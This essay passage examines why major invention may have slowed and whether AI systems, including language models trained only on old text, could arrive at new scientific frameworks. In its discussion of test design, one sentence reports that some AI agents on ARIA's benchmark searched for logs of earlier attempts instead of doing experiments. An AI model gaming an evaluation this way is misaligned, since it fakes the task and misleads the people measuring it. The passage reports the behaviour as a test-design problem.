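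Fort and colleagues measure major inventions by counting breakthrough patents, which they identify using Kelly and colleagues' method. The number of breakthrough patents surged in the late 1980s and 1990s, fell sharply, and had begun to recover by the end of the data. Fort and colleagues attribute the surge to the personal computer and the internet, and suggest that a new technology produces a temporary burst of ideas. Manufacturers' share of breakthroughs fell from 73 per cent in the 1970s to 12 per cent in the 2010s, while the share from firms in information industries, such as software and telecommunications, reached 37 per cent. The rise in breakthroughs per research dollar may therefore owe a lot to one group of technologies.

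These breakthroughs are also a much broader category than macroinventions. Fort and colleagues count the top 5 per cent of patents, whereas Nuvolari and colleagues counted the top 0.5 per cent in their English ranking. Fort and colleagues' breakthrough data end in 2011, before most deep learning patents.

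## What could explain a slowdown in major invention?

Nobody has settled whether major invention has slowed. Some proposed causes of a slowdown would reduce the number of major advances, while others would increase the research or minor work that accompanies each one without changing their number.

### Are the easy discoveries gone?

The simplest explanation is that researchers find the easiest ideas first. Economists call this "fishing out", since each catch leaves fewer fish in the pond. The best evidence is that the research effort needed for each gain in computer chips and crop yields has risen. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that plenty remains to discover, but that each fundamental advance takes exponentially more resources than the last.

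Nobody can count undiscovered ideas, so people tend to infer that ideas are running out from the same slowdown they want to explain. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) compares talk of exhaustion with the physicist Albert Michelson's belief, shortly before quantum theory and relativity, that physics was nearly complete. Michelson's mistake doesn't prove that everyone who says this is mistaken. He may also have been half right, because physicists in the 1890s may already have found most of what was easy to find with the concepts they had. New concepts end that kind of exhaustion, and figures on chips or crop yields don't show how many new frameworks are still to come.

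### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2005), Benjamin Jones starts from the fact that nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or they can learn a narrower area and depend on colleagues for the rest.

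In his model, a researcher who covers a share b of a field with knowledge of depth D pays (bD)^ε for an education. Education costs are a constant share of lifetime income, so they rise in step with productivity, X. The amount each person learns, bD, therefore grows like X^(1/ε). If depth grows like X^δ, the share each person covers shrinks whenever δ is greater than 1/ε. For example, if depth doubles but each person learns only 50 per cent more, each person covers a quarter less of the field.

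Jones tested the model on US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average team grew from 1.70 to 2.25 inventors. The age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, and the chance that a solo inventor changed fields between patents fell by about 6 per cent per decade. The model also predicts that inventors in every field should start at about the same age, because people would otherwise avoid the fields with the longest training. In fields with more to learn, inventors should specialise more rather than start later. Jones found an average starting age of about 29 in 30 of 36 fields, while team size ranged from 1.41 for amusement devices to 2.90 for drugs.

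The fishing-out explanation predicts none of these patterns, so they are good evidence that the burden of knowledge is real. The evidence on age is weaker than the rest. Jones could match birth dates for only 7.5 per cent of American inventors, and he looked mainly at people who first patented between 25 and 35, which shrinks the differences in average age between fields.

It is also unclear how much of a slowdown the burden of knowledge explains. Jones suggests that larger teams could account for a fall of about 50 per cent in patents per American researcher since 1975. But if inventors joined as many projects as before, the growth in team size would cut patents per inventor by only about 24 per cent.

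A blog post, *against the burden of knowledge*, objects that progress often makes old learning unnecessary. Astronomers who worked on Copernicus's system no longer had to study Ptolemy's for a lifetime. Scientists can also use an electron microscope without learning how to build one. A reader replied that students still learn Newton's physics before Einstein's, and that anyone developing a new theory has to master the old one to show why theirs is better. Copernicus, for example, knew Ptolemy's system thoroughly.

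In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge can fall when new ideas replace or simplify old ones, and he names Kuhn's paradigm shifts as one possible way this could happen. The people who create a new framework still bear the full burden, but their successors bear less of it. If new frameworks became rarer for some other reason, the burden would grow faster.

Christopher Esposito's research also suggests that old knowledge loses value. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *A Case Against Experience as a Central Driver of Innovation*, he found that inventors whose collaborator died aged 20 to 44 later produced 8 per cent fewer patents than those whose collaborator died aged 45 to 59. Esposito infers that younger inventors contribute fresher ideas, and that economists may overstate how much newcomers have to learn. Part of the difference could also be because younger collaborators would have had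 more working years left.

### Larger teams and older researchers

Specialists need colleagues, and larger teams may do a different kind of work. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied 65 million papers, patents and software products and found that small teams tend to disrupt earlier work and large teams tend to develop it. According to Wu and colleagues' inventory, a 2023 study found that people in teams spread over several places do less of the early, conceptual work.

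But the problem may determine the size of the team. The 2016 paper announcing the detection of gravitational waves, which Einstein had predicted a century earlier, had over a thousand authors. A team of three could not have built the detector, so it would not have done more original work on the same problem.

Researchers are also getting older. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 1.2 million American inventors in which patents from people in their twenties were far more disruptive than patents from people in their sixties and seventies. In another study they cite, scientists became less disruptive with age. But at the same career stage, scientists who started in the 1990s were also less disruptive than those who started in the 1960s, a difference that an ageing workforce can't explain.

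*Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that the quality of scientists' work declines throughout their careers. The decline is easy to miss because abler scientists keep publishing for longer, which also means that young researchers are less able on average. Moving money to young researchers could therefore have mixed results. *Age and scientific genius* (Jones, Reedy and Weinberg, 2014) reports that great work usually peaks in middle age, and that the average age at which scientists do it has risen substantially since the early twentieth century. The burden of knowledge would produce such a rise.

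### Crowded fields

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) argues that new ideas spread less easily in a field that publishes too many papers. Readers who can't keep up judge each paper by its relation to work they already know, so authors tie their papers to famous ones. New ideas also compete with one another for attention, and none may get enough to become widely known.

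They tested this on 90 million papers in 241 subjects. The first three columns below give their estimates, and multiplying the first by the third gives the last:

| Papers in the field that year | Share with a disruption score above zero | Share among the most disruptive 5 per cent of all papers | Number among the most disruptive 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
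| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

A hundredfold increase in papers thus goes with a roughly sevenfold increase in highly disruptive ones. Larger fields still produce more highly disruptive papers, but these make up a much smaller share of the total.

The ranking of the most cited papers also changes less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's list of the 50 most cited papers and the next year's rises from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000. In the largest fields, the top 1 per cent of papers receive as many citations each year as the year before, while those just below receive about 17 per cent fewer.

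Large fields also tend to be old, and an old field may have settled on its main papers for good reasons. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans separate the effects of size and age within each subject. A tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation between lists by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing does. On that estimate, a hundredfold increase accounts for only 0.18 of the 0.49 difference between small and large fields. Size still seems to matter, because even the same author cites famous papers more often as a field grows. Chu and Evans acknowledge they can't rule out other causes.

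A blog post about *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (PNAS, 2021) suggests that crowded fields can still adopt a new tool quickly if a small laboratory can check it for itself. CRISPR gene editing and deep learning spread quickly through very large fields because people could see that they worked. A new theory may take decades to test, so its spread depends much more on whether busy people are willing to consider it. The post offers no data, but if it is right, crowding holds back new frameworks more than new methods.

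### Safe projects

Funders may also select against novel proposals. Sobkowicz cites a field experiment in which grant evaluators gave the most novel proposals lower ratings, and notes that applicants sensibly respond by proposing more conventional projects. In *Academic Bubbles*, Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero (2026) suggest that crediting researchers mainly through citations may similarly attract too many of them to established fields.

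A bias against novelty could explain a slowdown only if it has become stronger or more widespread. The best evidence of such a trend in Wu and colleagues' inventory is a study by Shu and Pan. Shu and Pan found that papers that departed from their field's established style waited longer in review and received fewer citations. These papers also became less common between 1960 and 2010. The decline is consistent with growing caution, but authors might also have had fewer unusual ideas to submit.

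Academic grants don't explain what happens in companies, which do much of the research on chips and drugs. Firms have a reason to avoid radical products, which may destroy the market for products they already sell. Another study in the inventory attributes 52 per cent of a decline in disruptive patents to firms that deliberately prevent such inventions. That figure comes from a model fitted to data on the decline, and the size of the decline is disputed.

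### More researchers, more minor work

Average disruptiveness can also fall because minor work multiplies, even when nothing obstructs major work. Such dilution fits Park and colleagues' finding that the number of highly disruptive works hardly changed. Wu and colleagues cite a separate study of 41 million papers in which the number also stayed stable from 1965 to 2020.

Some dilution occurs without any extra research, because researchers under pressure to publish split one result across several papers. This lowers the average paper's score but doesn't affect measures that compare progress with spending. Where spending has also grown, dilution describes the slowdown without explaining why so many additional researchers have produced so few additional major advances.

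One possible explanation is that the people added to research were less suited to it, as Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*. Between 1960 and 2017, the number of American researchers rose sixfold, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. If most of the people best at research were already doing it, the expansion must have drawn in people less suited to it. Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings. People who left research for other graduate jobs had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin between research and other work are less able than the average researcher. Using their model, they estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49 per cent, mainly because many more people went to college.

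The fall in researchers' average ability stops once researchers stop growing as a share of the workforce, so Ekerdt and Wu call it transitional. Average ability would not recover, but it would no longer reduce growth further. Earlier estimates treated the whole decline in research productivity as permanent. Separating out the temporary part makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, or half a percentage point a year higher in one standard model.

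In the appendix to a later version, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) add more direct evidence. A younger generation of American scientists and engineers had lower aptitude scores than an older one, while other workers' scores showed no such shift. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 40 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for year, field and number of co-authors. Ekerdt and Wu concede that a growing burden of knowledge could explain part of the citation gap.

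Even if average research productivity has fallen, the number of major advances need not have. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, which draws on a national survey of professors, finds that research productivity is highly skewed. If a few exceptional people make most major discoveries, hiring many others lowers the average without removing those few. Self-selection therefore explains a lower average well, but it explains a shortage of major inventions only if the newcomers hinder the exceptional researchers.

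### Exceptions in fetal surgery and AI

A general exhaustion of ideas should affect every field, but Wu and colleagues list several exceptions. AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, as did papers on fetal surgery between 1975 and 2021. Economics papers that used machine learning became more disruptive than other economics papers after 2010. A study of 175 fields found that disruptiveness is highest when a field is new and declines as it matures.

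The age of a field explains these cases better than a general exhaustion of ideas does. They are still consistent with exhaustion within each field, because people in a new field have had less time to solve its easy problems. AI is not a young field, however, since its papers in the data go back to 1950. The age of the approach seems to have mattered there instead, as deep learning gave researchers a new set of easy problems.

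AI is also hard for Chu and Evans to explain, because it is among the ten largest subjects in their data. Crowding evidently didn't stop deep learning, perhaps because its results were easy to check. Fetal surgeons deal with much the same journals and funders as other surgeons, so cautious institutions alone can't cause a decline.

The exceptions are only modest evidence. Among so many fields, a few would probably rise by chance. The AI series ends in 2019, before its newest papers had much time to collect citations. AI patents became less disruptive.

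### Which explanations apply to new frameworks?

| Explanation | Novelty it mainly affects | Effect on the number of major advances |
|---|---|---|
| Easy discoveries are gone | elements and combinations within a framework | falls until a new framework arrives |
| Burden of knowledge | any kind, especially combinations across fields | falls for a given number of researchers |
| Larger teams and older researchers | any kind, perhaps frameworks most | uncertain |
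| Crowded fields | frameworks and other ideas that are slow to test | fewer gain acceptance |
| Safe projects | frameworks and searches for new elements | falls |
| Dilution | none in particular | none |
| Less suited researchers | any kind | probably small |

Most of these explanations can be true together, and some would cause others. The burden of knowledge leads people to specialise and form larger teams. Expanding research brings in less suited people, whose papers crowd the journals, and this crowding gives authors a reason to stay close to famous work.

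However, the more of the decline one explanation accounts for, the less is left for the others. If productivity growth stayed roughly constant while the number of researchers rose sixfold, growth per researcher fell to about a sixth. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that a fall in researchers' average ability accounts for a factor of about two, which leaves a roughly threefold fall for everything else. The exhaustion of ideas and the burden of knowledge are especially hard to separate. As Benjamin Jones admits, either could make individual researchers less productive, and the larger teams and later starts that indicate a burden don't rule out exhaustion.

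A shortage of new frameworks would worsen two possible causes of a slowdown. Researchers would keep using up the problems that the old concepts let them study, and the amount they had to learn would keep growing. This would happen whether nobody had thought of a better framework or the field had ignored one.

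## Could an AI system arrive at a new conceptual framework?

A shortage of new frameworks would matter less if AI systems could produce them. Several critics argue that present systems can't. Since early 2026, researchers have tried to test this by training large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to predict text, only on old books and newspapers.

### Collins on language and community

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins distinguishes closed problems from open ones. In a closed problem, people already agree on what the objects are and what counts as data. Chess is closed, and Collins thinks molecular biology is too, because nobody disputes the entities its researchers study any longer. Computers do well at closed problems. In the 1980s some people claimed that a program called BACON had rediscovered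 Kepler's laws, but they had given it clean data that already fitted the laws. Kepler's own problem was open, because he had to separate data from noise before he could find a pattern.

Collins holds that knowledge belongs to groups rather than to individual brains. Nobody controls English, and people learn it by immersion among its speakers. The specialist language of a science works the same way, and its practitioners extend it together when they meet something unforeseen. In the early 1970s, for example, physicists disagreed about whether Joseph Weber had detected gravitational waves. Collins, who studied the dispute, pointed out that they could not tell whether a detector worked without knowing whether there were waves to detect, so they had to settle by argument what would count as a detection. On this view, an LLM can imitate such a community from its writings but takes no part in changing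 its language.

However, a new framework can begin without new words. Einstein proposed in 1905 that light comes in separate packets, but physicists adopted the word "photon" only after 1926. Coining terms is also not the obstacle for AI systems. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that cooperating AI agents can drift from ordinary language into codes of their own, though these codes are not scientific concepts because they don't explain or measure anything new.

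Collins could reply that he means a shared practice by "language." His argument would then be stronger on how a field accepts a framework than on who can propose one. Einstein worked out most of general relativity with one or two collaborators, and other physicists decided later whether to adopt it. An AI system could also submit its ideas to physicists, or work with them every day. Collins's answer to whether computers can reproduce human intelligence is "Not yet," which is milder than his title.

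### Sutton on learning from examples

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in June 2026 that generative AI trained by supervised learning cannot make novel discoveries. Supervised learning trains a program to reproduce examples that people supply, which for a language model are the next words in existing texts.

Suppose that in books from before 1900, 99 of every 100 sentences about what light travels through name the ether, and one names something else. Training penalises a language model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual word. If the model gives "ether" a 99 per cent chance, its average penalty is 0.056. If it gives both answers even odds, the average is 0.69, about twelve times as large. Training therefore pushes the model towards the consensus in the books, and penalises it for departing from that consensus even when there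 is good reason to doubt the ether.

Good predictions don't guarantee a good theory either. In a 2025 experiment that Zahavy cites, Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. According to Zhang Jiaxin's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?", 2026), the model ended up with a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

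But a model trained on the ether sentences would still give the unusual answer about once in a hundred attempts. Supervised learning provides no way to find out that this answer is better. Companies now add reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. Many systems can also run programs or submit proofs to a checker. Combining these methods can take a system beyond its examples. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that it estimated, based on human games, a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo had also learned by playing against itself, and it chose the move anyway and won the game. Shalyt and colleagues cite this move as part of their evidence that "there is no fundamental limit on AI creativity."

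Sutton may therefore be right about supervised learning without having shown anything about systems that also learn by trial and error. Their own weakness is that they need a score. A game of Go has a winner and a proof is either valid or not, but a new framework may look no better than the old one for years. Copernicus's first predictions of planetary positions were not clearly more accurate than Ptolemy's.

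### What would have told a machine to replace Newton?

Zahavy accepts that AI systems can generalise from data and derive consequences from assumptions, but he thinks LLMs cannot make the jump to a new explanation. A system rewarded for reducing errors would have found almost none in Newton's theory of gravity. It might well have explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet, Vulcan, rather than by curved space, because curved space made the theory more complicated before it made it simpler.

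Zahavy concedes that a model could notice that Maxwell's constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time. He also accepts that a model given Einstein's principles could plausibly derive his equations, and that it could have caught Einstein's mistake about weak fields by dropping assumptions in turn and checking what followed. Zahavy lists seven requirements that Einstein placed on the theory, which can be kept or dropped in only 128 combinations. But he argues that a model could not supply the principle that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Einstein reached it by imagining how it feels to fall, so Zahavy recommends giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act.

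Yet Newton had published something close to that principle in 1687. He stated in a corollary in the *Principia* that if bodies all undergo the same acceleration in the same direction, they move relative to one another as if they were not accelerating. This is what happens inside a falling lift, and a reader can learn it without having fallen. For two centuries people could read the corollary but did not see that a theory of gravity should start from it.

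That suggests AI systems have more trouble selecting ideas than imagining them, and Shalyt and colleagues also see selection as the main difficulty. They write that novel ideas are easy to find in a large enough search space. It is much harder to judge which odd idea is worth ten years of work. Physicists seldom write down how they make that judgment, so models have little to learn it from, and training models to give plausible answers makes them less likely to keep pursuing an unpopular idea. Shalyt and colleagues found no case up to July 2026 in which an AI system had made a discovery in physics by introducing a new principle or mathematical framework. They see this as a gap in present methods, and suggest training systems to propose temporary axioms, work out their consequences and revise the axioms when they fail.

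### The 1911 test

Zhang Jiaxin reports that at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed training a model only on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity. Hassabis regards this as a test of general intelligence in machines.

The test needs a language model trained only on text written before a chosen year, called a frozen-date model. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to forget the past century doesn't work reliably, especially when the later knowledge bears on a question only indirectly. Researchers can stop a modern system from searching for recent papers, but *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) treats what the model learned in training as a remaining threat.

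A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in 1907, and in June 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight. A complete library up to the end of 1911 would therefore contain the jump that Zahavy thinks LLMs cannot make. The model would still have to find the equations, which was hard for Einstein, but a test of the jump itself would need a cutoff of 1906 or earlier.

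In May 2026 five researchers proposed a stricter protocol for tests of this kind. The developers first submit their system's design and training procedure. A committee then chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles the knowledge that came before it. The testers tell the system which problems scientists faced at the time and act as its research assistants. They supply the result of any measurement it requests, provided that someone could have made that measurement in that period. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or better.

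Choosing the breakthrough after the design is fixed is an improvement, because developers can't tune a system to one famous case. Providing research assistants also addresses part of Collins's objection, since the system must decide which data it needs. But it is very hard to describe a problem without giving away the solution. For special relativity, the proposal suggests asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this in 1905, when Einstein deduced it from his theory, and the first direct measurement came in 1938.

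The strict pass mark could also mislead. A system that produced Nordström's consistent but mistaken theory of gravity would fail the test, even though it would have shown that machines can construct new frameworks.

### Hla's model from before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made one of the first attempts. His model, Machina Mirabilis or GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). He trained it on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900, then further on physics texts from the period. He hoped it would produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity.

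Hla also used reinforcement learning, so Sutton's argument does not strictly apply to this model. His model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes giving the model evidence for the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, or for radioactive decay. He then trained it to reason about why the physics of its time fails to explain that evidence. This version scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation, and a later one did better. The score is hard to interpret without knowing how a modern model of the same size would do.

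Zhang Jiaxin, summarising a report in *Nature*, writes that the model mostly failed. It produced plausible sentences in the style of old physics books without connecting the phenomena. Its best answer, on the photoelectric effect, was that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's idea of 1905, but the model did not develop it.

Einstein's work went well beyond the idea of "independent pulses". If each packet of light carries energy in proportion to its frequency, violet light at 400 nanometres carries 3.1 electronvolts per packet and red light at 700 nanometres carries about 1.8. Freeing an electron from sodium takes about 2.3 electronvolts. Violet light should therefore release electrons with up to 0.8 electronvolts to spare, however dim it is, and red light should ordinarily release none, however bright. Robert Millikan tested this a decade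 later. These predictions don't follow from "independent pulses" alone, and Newton had already described light as a stream of particles.

For general relativity, Hla gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, which contains the decisive idea. In other ways he asked for more than Hassabis does, because a model trained only on text up to 1900 has no special relativity or four-dimensional spacetime to build on. It would also have little chance to learn the calculus of curved spaces, which Ricci and Levi-Civita set out only in 1900, in French. Hla has since trained a model on about 40 billion tokens of English text from before 1905. According to its model card, *GPT-1905*, the training text includes Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of electrons but nothing about special relativity. That makes the model a fairer candidate for rediscovering that theory.

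### Talkie-1930

Talkie-1930 is a larger model, with 13 billion parameters. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They mention Hassabis's question, but Talkie can't be used to answer it, because general relativity was published fifteen years before the model's cutoff and its training data includes long discussions of the theory.

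Talkie could attempt discoveries made after 1930. Levine and colleagues suggest the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, Chester Carlson's photocopying process, and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. The helicopter and the photocopier combined known effects and devices, whereas Turing's paper gave mathematicians an exact concept of computation that they had lacked. A model that arrived at only the helicopter and the photocopier would be good at recombining existing ideas.

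Levine and colleagues have not reported such a trial. In the closest test, they showed the model a few programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked it to write others. All of its correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, it received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This shows some ability to use an unfamiliar system of concepts, but the system came from the examples.

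Size limits what any of these models can do. The last column below is a rough estimate, six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, is there for comparison.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Tokens | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1899 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-1905 | 1904 | 3.3 billion | 40 billion | 8 × 10²⁰ |
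| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Llama 3.1 | 2023 | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 4 × 10²⁵ |

Llama 3.1 took nearly 2,000 times as much computation as Talkie and nearly 100,000 times as much as Hla's first model. More computers would close only part of the gap, because old text is limited. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. An earlier cutoff date would leave less text to train on.

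Old text is also worse to learn from, because computers have to read it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer transcription systems make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts that the model is not supposed to see.

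### Leaks from the future

Later knowledge also gets into the training data when libraries misdate books or editors add modern introductions to old ones. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms, yet an early version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt's laws of the 1930s, and the current one contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Hla states in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that his standard model was trained on some text from after 1900, so he trained a cleaner version. A remark by the standard model about pulses of light could come from that later text.

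The usual check for leaks is to measure a model's surprise at descriptions of events from different years. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and finds that surprise begins to rise around a model's cutoff and stays higher afterwards. This is some evidence against large leaks, but a similar rise can have other causes. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a model of classical Chinese, tried the method on historical annals and found that surprise also rose after 1840, by a factor of 1.09, for a model whose training collection contained the annals.

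Tests on political events may also miss the leaks that matter most here. A model can show no knowledge of either world war and still have learned about relativity from a misdated lecture. A 5,000-token lecture would be about one four-millionth of Hla's data.

Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides from the period, but had Claude, a modern model from Anthropic, grade Talkie's answers. They acknowledge that this grading influences Talkie's behaviour, and after this process an earlier version produced numbered lists like those on a modern website. The danger is greater in a test of discovery, because a grader trained on modern physics may reward steps in the right direction before the model's own reasoning supports them.

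### Prompts chosen with hindsight

Even if no later text leaked into a pre-1900 model's training data, the questions people ask still give it information. A prompt about the photoelectric effect indicates that this effect, out of everything odd in the physics of 1900, is worth explaining. The prompt may also include a later result, such as Philipp Lenard's finding, first reported in 1902, that brighter light does not give the electrons more energy.

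According to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, physicists did not give up the ether when the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Lorentz kept the ether by proposing that moving objects shrink slightly. In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the programmer Pavel Panchekha doubts that scientists before Einstein could have written a prompt that would lead a model to special relativity.

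That goes too far if a prompt can be as open as "find two accepted theories that conflict", which a physicist in 1904 could have written. A fair test could also give the model dozens of puzzles from the period, including false ones. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and many colleagues reported confirming it before others showed it did not exist. A model that set N-rays aside and concentrated on the speed of light would show the judgment that Shalyt and colleagues think is missing.

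### How much would a pass or a failure prove?

The failures so far are very weak evidence that AI systems cannot create new conceptual frameworks. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI systems in general can or cannot do so. Even if they can, a model as small as Hla's might still fail 999 times in 1,000, so seeing it fail should lower that person's estimate of the chance that they can only from 50 per cent to 49.97.

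A better experiment would include a control. Levine and colleagues have trained a "modern twin" of Talkie, which has the same design but learned from text on today's web. If the twin can't explain general relativity correctly after reading about it, nobody should expect the old-text model to invent it. If the twin can explain it easily and the old-text model still fails to invent it, even with a good library and an open prompt, that would be some evidence against the method.

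A pass would be more informative, if the prompt was open and a search of the training data found no leak. It would refute the claim that LLMs are incapable of such a step, but it would not show that they can do the same at the present frontier, where the remaining problems may be harder or impossible to test by experiment. Shalyt and colleagues would find it useful to learn that systems could rediscover old theories but produced no new ones, because the obstacle might then lie in physics.

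Tests set in invented worlds avoid both the shortage of text and most of the leaks. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Dong Zhang, 2026) questions leading models about worlds with unfamiliar physics to separate reasoning from recall. The British research agency ARIA (2026) has built a benchmark named after Einstein in which AI agents must work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments. Full-sized modern systems can take these tests, but the designers choose what the agents can observe and do. If the designers also provide the right quantities to measure, the agents only need to find a law, as BACON did with Kepler's data.

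Recall helps present systems. In *InquiTree* (2026), which tests AI agents on research problems taken from published papers, nearly every model did worse on papers that appeared after its training ended, though the later papers might have been harder. To avoid both this problem and the leaks, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) ranks a trial on an unsolved problem above any rediscovery, as long as the organisers record the question, the available information and the human help before anyone knows the answer. But a new framework can take a long time to check. Astronomers confirmed Einstein's prediction about starlight in 1919, four years after he completed general relativity, but physicists did not detect gravitational waves until 2015.

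## Have AI's research results so far needed new ideas?

Unsolved problems can test AI systems without the risk that later discoveries have leaked into their training data. In autumn 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. That year, researchers also studied large numbers of AI-written hypotheses and papers in other fields.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some trivial ones. This hypothesis is still unproven. If it is true, it limits how far the number of primes can stray from the standard estimate. There are roughly 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes up to 10¹⁰⁰, and the estimate would miss the real count by at most about 10⁵¹, so nearly half of its 98 digits would be right.

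AI systems first proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which allows the zeros to lie some distance from the line. The error in the example could then be as large as, say, 10⁹⁰, leaving about the first seven digits correct. This proof was one of 377 results that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Number theorists have worked through it, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that it introduced no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would have to. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, who helped develop some of the techniques it uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". His involvement makes him a good judge of where those techniques came from, but perhaps also quick to notice the familiar parts.

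The proof of the full hypothesis followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that there was no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community confirmed the proof the next day.

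The argument builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for the related problem of counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there are at most 100 solutions. Differentiating the polynomial reveals repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative, which made the method hard to apply to primes. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in theta lifts, an existing construction that turns one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift imitates the repetition of a zero, and Claude proposed chaining about √X of them to study the primes up to X, or about a million lifts for primes up to a trillion.

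The main parts are therefore decades old, but the plan for joining them was new. Specialists' first impressions fit this. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio described the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. But nobody yet understands the whole argument. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

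Within a week, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines, with a compact edition of 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed AI systems in writing a 265-page guide. As Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements and doesn't fully prove any of them. Other mathematicians have started a public project to extract a readable proof. One of its four goals is to study the new mathematics in the proof, according to Torres (2026) in *Society of AI Scientists, GRH Polymath, literature tools benchmarked*. They may find a new concept there, so "mostly combination" is a provisional description.

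### Three other famous problems

Later in October, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. Waves can pile up at one point for a moment, as light does at the focus of a lens. Roughly, the conjecture is that they can't stay so concentrated, so their average over time is smoother than a snapshot. Long before OpenAI's models proved it, mathematicians had established its importance by showing that a proof would settle several other central conjectures, including Kakeya's, about how little room one needs to turn a needle.

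On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a result about the limits of calculation that Scott Aaronson discussed on his blog. The result concerns two numbers computed from a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each formula has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A standard shortcut finds the determinant with fewer than 3,000 multiplications, because the minus signs let terms cancel. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and that the number of steps it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

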